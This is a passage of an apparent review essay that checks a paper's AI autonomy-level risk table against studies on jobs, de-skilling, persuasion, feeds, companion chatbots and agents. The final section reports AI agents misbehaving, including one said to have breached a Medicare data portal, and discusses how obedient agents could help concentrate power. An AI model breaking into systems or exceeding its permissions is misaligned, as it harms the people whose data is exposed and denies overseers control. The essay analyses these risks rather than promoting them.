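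In June 2026, Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features. Agarwal and Sen doubt that opting out will bring many readers back, because a summary written from other sources would still answer the question.

The evidence on publishers supports the idea that AI can disrupt an industry while people remain in charge of each task. But most of that evidence concerns Autonomy Level 2. Plain search, which the paper lists at Autonomy Level 1, helped publishers find readers.

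### Does job loss follow automation?

Mass labor displacement is listed three Autonomy Levels higher than industry disruption. This is possibly because AI mostly helps workers at the lower levels (augmentation) but does their tasks in their place at the higher levels (automation).

The most discussed data on this come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, revised August 2026). The three Stanford researchers used records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of US workers through June 2026, to compare occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI. They found no widespread displacement across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of workers of similar age in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced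 workers had no comparable gap.

The 19% is a relative figure. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports that employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them.

Their results also fit the idea that job loss follows automation. The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks. Where people used it more to complement their work, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at reproducing written knowledge, which is much of what a new graduate offers, and worse at reproducing what people learn through practice.

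They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

Timing is the main objection that Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) raise in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. Using monthly unemployment insurance records, they found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out that November, and then levelled off. The rise tracked US interest rates. AI exposure seemed to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release when they ignored interest rates, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed exposed occupations to respond more strongly to those rates.

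Unemployment insurance records are a poor way to detect the gap in the payroll data, because graduates who can't find a first job often can't claim benefits. Frank and colleagues recognized this and also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts, and again the change started before ChatGPT's release. Graduates whose courses covered more of the skills that language models affect found their first job faster after the release, which suggests that AI had not made those skills worthless.

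Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap remains when they control for exposure to interest-rate increases, and that it kept widening well after rates peaked. The LinkedIn data on new jobs end in December 2024, so they can't show what caused the widening from 15% to 19%. Interest rates also don't obviously explain why young workers would do worse mainly where people use AI to automate. AI probably explains some of the recent gap, but an estimate that attributes all of the change since November 2022 to AI is probably too high.

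*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews several other studies, which are similarly divided. Johnston and Makridis found average employment gains in more exposed sectors but declines where AI substitutes more directly for workers, which supports the distinction between automation and augmentation. Humlum and Vestergaard concluded that AI adoption was not the main driver of falling early-career employment in Denmark. Chandar, who co-wrote "Canaries in the Coal Mine", found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in a US government household survey.

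*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) reports a much sharper split, but it is weaker evidence. The study used the language model GPT-4o mini to write 8,356 hypothetical scenarios of what could go wrong if AI agents took on or assisted with 2,078 real job tasks, and to label each as a result of automation or augmentation. Automation accounted for 98.8% of the scenarios about employment displacement, while augmentation accounted for 97.0% of those about capability erosion, which includes workers losing skills or no longer checking the AI's output.

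The 98.8% figure represents 81 of only 82 scenarios about displacement. The result is also close to true by definition, because La Malfa and colleagues defined automation as complete replacement of the human task. The 45 workers they asked to rate a sample of the scenarios found them plausible, but the scenarios are not observed job losses. La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as estimates of how often these risks occur in real workplaces.

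If automation does cause job loss, smaller losses could start well below Autonomy Level 4. Suppose a manager asks a language model for a market summary that a junior analyst used to write. The manager is using AI as a Consultant, at Autonomy Level 2, but the model has automated the analyst's task. If enough managers do this, their companies may hire fewer analysts. This would fit the payroll data, in which young workers are hurt by reduced hiring rather than mass layoffs. The table's Level 4 entry still makes sense if "mass" means displacement across most of the economy.

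So far, wide use of AI has not caused mass displacement. Frank and colleagues cite Danish research that found near-universal chatbot use in workplaces that support it, with no measurable effect on earnings. They also cite a US survey that found small wage gains and no fall in employment or job openings in exposed occupations. The payroll data through June 2026 also show no economy-wide displacement. This evidence is consistent with placing mass displacement at a high Autonomy Level, but also with employers being slow to reorganize their work around AI.

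## Risks to users, relationships and human control

The remaining risks in the autonomy table concern AI's effects on its users and, at the highest level, whether people stay in control. Large experiments now provide evidence for some of these risks, while the case for others rests mostly on argument.

### De-skilling at Autonomy Level 1

People who hand a sub-task to a tool get less practice at it. The most discussed evidence that this matters comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The software used here is clearly AI as a Tool, because it marks suspicious spots on the screen but the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove.

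*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction (795 patients) and the three months after (648 patients). The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, found advanced adenomas about as often as before.

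Other explanations are possible. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the study didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which could significantly affect how many adenomas they find.

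Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the same journal, accepted the drop but called it "skill reallocation". Doctors who expect the software to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. They argued that this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals let unaided skills lapse, so they recommended regular practice with the AI off. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

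Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use and found no significant loss of skill (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

| Doctors | Detection rate before AI | Detection rate without AI, later | Doctors still using AI on other days? |
|---|---|---|---|
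| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | Yes |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | No |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | No |

The Norwegian rates are based on polyps of at least 5 mm, not adenomas, so only the changes are comparable across countries. The rise among inexperienced doctors was not significant after adjusting for differences between patients, and some of these doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase.

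Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, and may have kept waiting for its marks when the software was off. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that such an effect could fade once the AI is gone. The experienced doctors in their study also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they had little reason to depend on it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical de-skilling only in the Polish study. That evidence fits short-term over-reliance, the table's example of de-skilling, better than a lasting loss of skill. De-skilling in this weaker sense seems rightly placed at Autonomy Level 1, since a tool that only marks spots on a screen may be enough to cause it.

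### Over-trust and manipulation at Autonomy Level 2

Over-trust can do harm on first use, unlike de-skilling, which builds up over time. Van de Sande and colleagues describe a form of over-trust called automation bias, in which a clinician defers to an AI suggestion even when it is wrong. The risk of over-trust plausibly grows when AI acts as a Consultant because its work is harder to check. A writer can judge a grammar checker's suggestion at a glance, but verifying a summary of ten reports may require reading them.

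The risk probably starts earlier, though, because doctors can feel pressure to agree with an AI even when it is only a tool. Allan Tucker of Brunel University, also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggested that doctors may feel safer agreeing with an AI than defending a decision to overrule it.

The best evidence on manipulation comes from studies of political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models argued for assigned positions in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. When told to use plenty of facts and evidence, they shifted opinions by 10.6 points.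 A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points. The models could draw on people's initial views and, in some versions, on details such as age, gender and party. The study therefore provides little support for the word "targeted" in the table's entry, although a company with years of someone's private messages might tailor arguments more effectively.

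The experiments are also relevant to over-trust, because people moved towards the AI's position even when many of its claims were wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

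In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, using facts and evidence changed opinions most but increased signatures least.

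The effect on petition signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which is hard to call manipulation. Participants were also paid, and signing a petition takes little effort. Hackenburg and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a survey would be getting people to talk to the AI at all.

In both studies the AI could only reply, so manipulation needs no more autonomy than a Consultant has, and in that sense its placement at that level is right. But the researchers, not the participants, set the AI's goal, and Autonomy Levels don't account for instructions from anyone other than the user. A chatbot told by a campaign to win votes could be much more manipulative than one without that instruction, yet have the same Autonomy Level.

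### Radicalization and the recommender feed

A recommender system, one of the table's examples at Autonomy Level 2, could radicalize people by showing them increasingly extreme material because such material holds their attention.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). After about seven weeks, people who had switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one held views on policy and current events that were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

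Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off. This might also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effect.

These results are weak evidence of radicalization. The feed didn't change which party people identified with or make them more hostile to the other side. The evidence for a shift in opinion also comes from only about 1,200 people, who had been using the chronological feed before the experiment and may differ from the majority who used the default. A seven-week study of ordinary users could easily miss a small number who became extremists.

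A feed also probably doesn't belong at a level where AI acts "only when invoked by a human". Users invoke the feed in a sense when they open the app, but they don't ask for any particular post. The algorithmic feed was X's default, and 76% of participants were already using it. A feed that chooses what comes next and learns from what people click looks more like Autonomy Level 4, where AI drives the interaction and a human gives feedback.

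Moving recommenders to Autonomy Level 4 would create another problem because, according to the table, that level becomes possible with Exceptional narrow AI, and social networks were using feed algorithms long before anyone had shown that they met this standard. People let a feed take the lead because a bad recommendation wastes only a few seconds, so the capability needed to unlock an Autonomy Level probably depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

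### Attachment to chatbots at Autonomy Level 3

When AI helps set goals and holds a conversation, people may start to treat it as a person, but it is less clear whether this harms them.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Chatting with Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

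But people who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. A greater impact doesn't necessarily mean harm, because the measure ignored direction and gave the same score to a person who found the chatbot very helpful as to one who found it very harmful. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign people to see a chatbot as humanlike, so other differences between people might explain the link.

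*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, which gives some reassurance about addiction. However, the participants were paid to try Replika, and people who seek out a companion chatbot may be more likely to get attached.

A larger study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found more worrying patterns. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more emotionally, even after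 accounting for their starting levels on these measures.

The researchers did not control how much time people spent chatting, so lonely people may have chosen to chat more. Use averaged about five minutes a day and reached almost 28 for the heaviest user. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would have been without it. Emotional dependence was low to begin with, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

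Two of the results fit the table poorly. With time spent held constant, people who used the engaging voice were less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, even though the voice was more humanlike. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence than open-ended ones. One of the assigned non-personal topics was how historical events shaped modern technology, and discussing that is closer to consulting an AI than to having a relationship with it.

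Companion chatbots are a sensible example of Autonomy Level 3, but attachment can probably start at Autonomy Level 2. It may depend more on how much time people spend with a chatbot and what they want from it than on whether the chatbot acts as an equal.

### Ennui and human exceptionalism at Autonomy Level 4

The table lists protein folding as an example of AI as an Expert, which seems to be the wrong level. A biologist chooses a protein, gives AlphaFold its amino-acid sequence and decides what to do with the predicted structure. AlphaFold does not lead the research and works only when someone calls on it, so by the table's definitions it is a Consultant. The autonomy levels depend on who directs the work, not on how well the system performs.

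Some recent work in mathematics and computer science fits Autonomy Level 4 much better than AlphaFold does. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a faster way to find the cheapest set of connections for a network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, they credited the main ideas entirely to AI and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

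The level of autonomy can also change during a single project. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month, guided Anthropic's AI model Claude at first. But "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he said in remarks published by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

"Societal-scale ennui" presumably means that many people lose their sense of purpose because AI does the work that gave them one. "Decline of human exceptionalism" presumably means that people stop seeing human abilities as special. There is little evidence for either. Aaronson wrote that another AI-assisted result would have been among the best of 2025, yet he had almost forgotten it a few days after it appeared. This suggests that great results feel less special when there are many of them, but one expert's reaction during an extraordinary month is very weak evidence about society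 as a whole.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that people could lose the ability to choose well by relying on AI that always acts in their interests. If AI became much better than people at making decisions, those who decided for themselves would get worse results, so they would hand over more and more choices, from what to eat to whom to date. Institutions would also come to prefer the AI's decisions. Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot, and considers it an existential risk even if people are happy.

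The weakest step in Krook's argument is the assumption that people will give up a choice whenever AI would choose better. People often care about doing something themselves. They still play chess, for example, even though programs have been better than every human for years. The argument is stronger for high-stakes decisions, such as medical treatment, where insisting on one's own judgment could be harmful.

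Neither risk clearly requires AI to lead. A mathematician could feel just as outclassed by a program that only answers questions, if its answers are good enough. Human exceptionalism in particular seems to depend more on what AI can do than on who directs it. Ennui fits Autonomy Level 4 better, because people who only check an AI's work may find that less satisfying than doing the work themselves.

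### Agents and power at Autonomy Level 5

The table lists autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked", which is out of date. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Krook cites an estimate by Thomas Kwa and colleagues that the length of tasks AI can do doubles about every seven months. Task length measures what agents can do, not how much freedom people give them, since an agent can work for a long time and still need permission for important steps.

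Companies have released agents without waiting for them to meet the paper's definition of Autonomy Level 5, which assumes that the system is aligned. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, according to the magazine Information Age.

Published incidents can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody has published a matching count of the tasks that went well. It is also hard to tell which cases involve misalignment. An agent that breaks into a system might be pursuing an aim its developer never intended, or it might have misunderstood what it was allowed to do. According to ABC News, OpenAI said that one set of cases might be harmless over-persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation.

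Whichever explanation is right, the incidents support listing misalignment as a risk of autonomous agents, because an agent with access to real systems can do damage before anyone checks its work. They also suggest that the risk arises before Autonomy Level 5 as the paper defines it, since people can give an agent a great deal of freedom before it is reliable enough to justify it.

AI can concentrate power even when it does exactly what its owner wants. In the persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found a 3.5-point difference in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training. They warn that powerful groups with privileged access to such training methods could use them to shape public opinion and gain more power. The AI in these experiments only held conversations, so this route to power doesn't require autonomous AI.

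The same study found a reason to doubt that the advantage would last. When the researchers added a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies, a small open model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. This technique gives more people access to persuasive AI, but it also helps extremists and hostile governments.

Autonomous AI could make concentration of power much worse. Someone who wants to seize or abuse power usually needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers, officials and employees can refuse or report what they see. A group with enough obedient, capable AI agents would need fewer of those people. This is a good reason to list the risk at Autonomy Level 5, but the danger depends at least as much on who owns the most capable AI and who can hold its owners to account.
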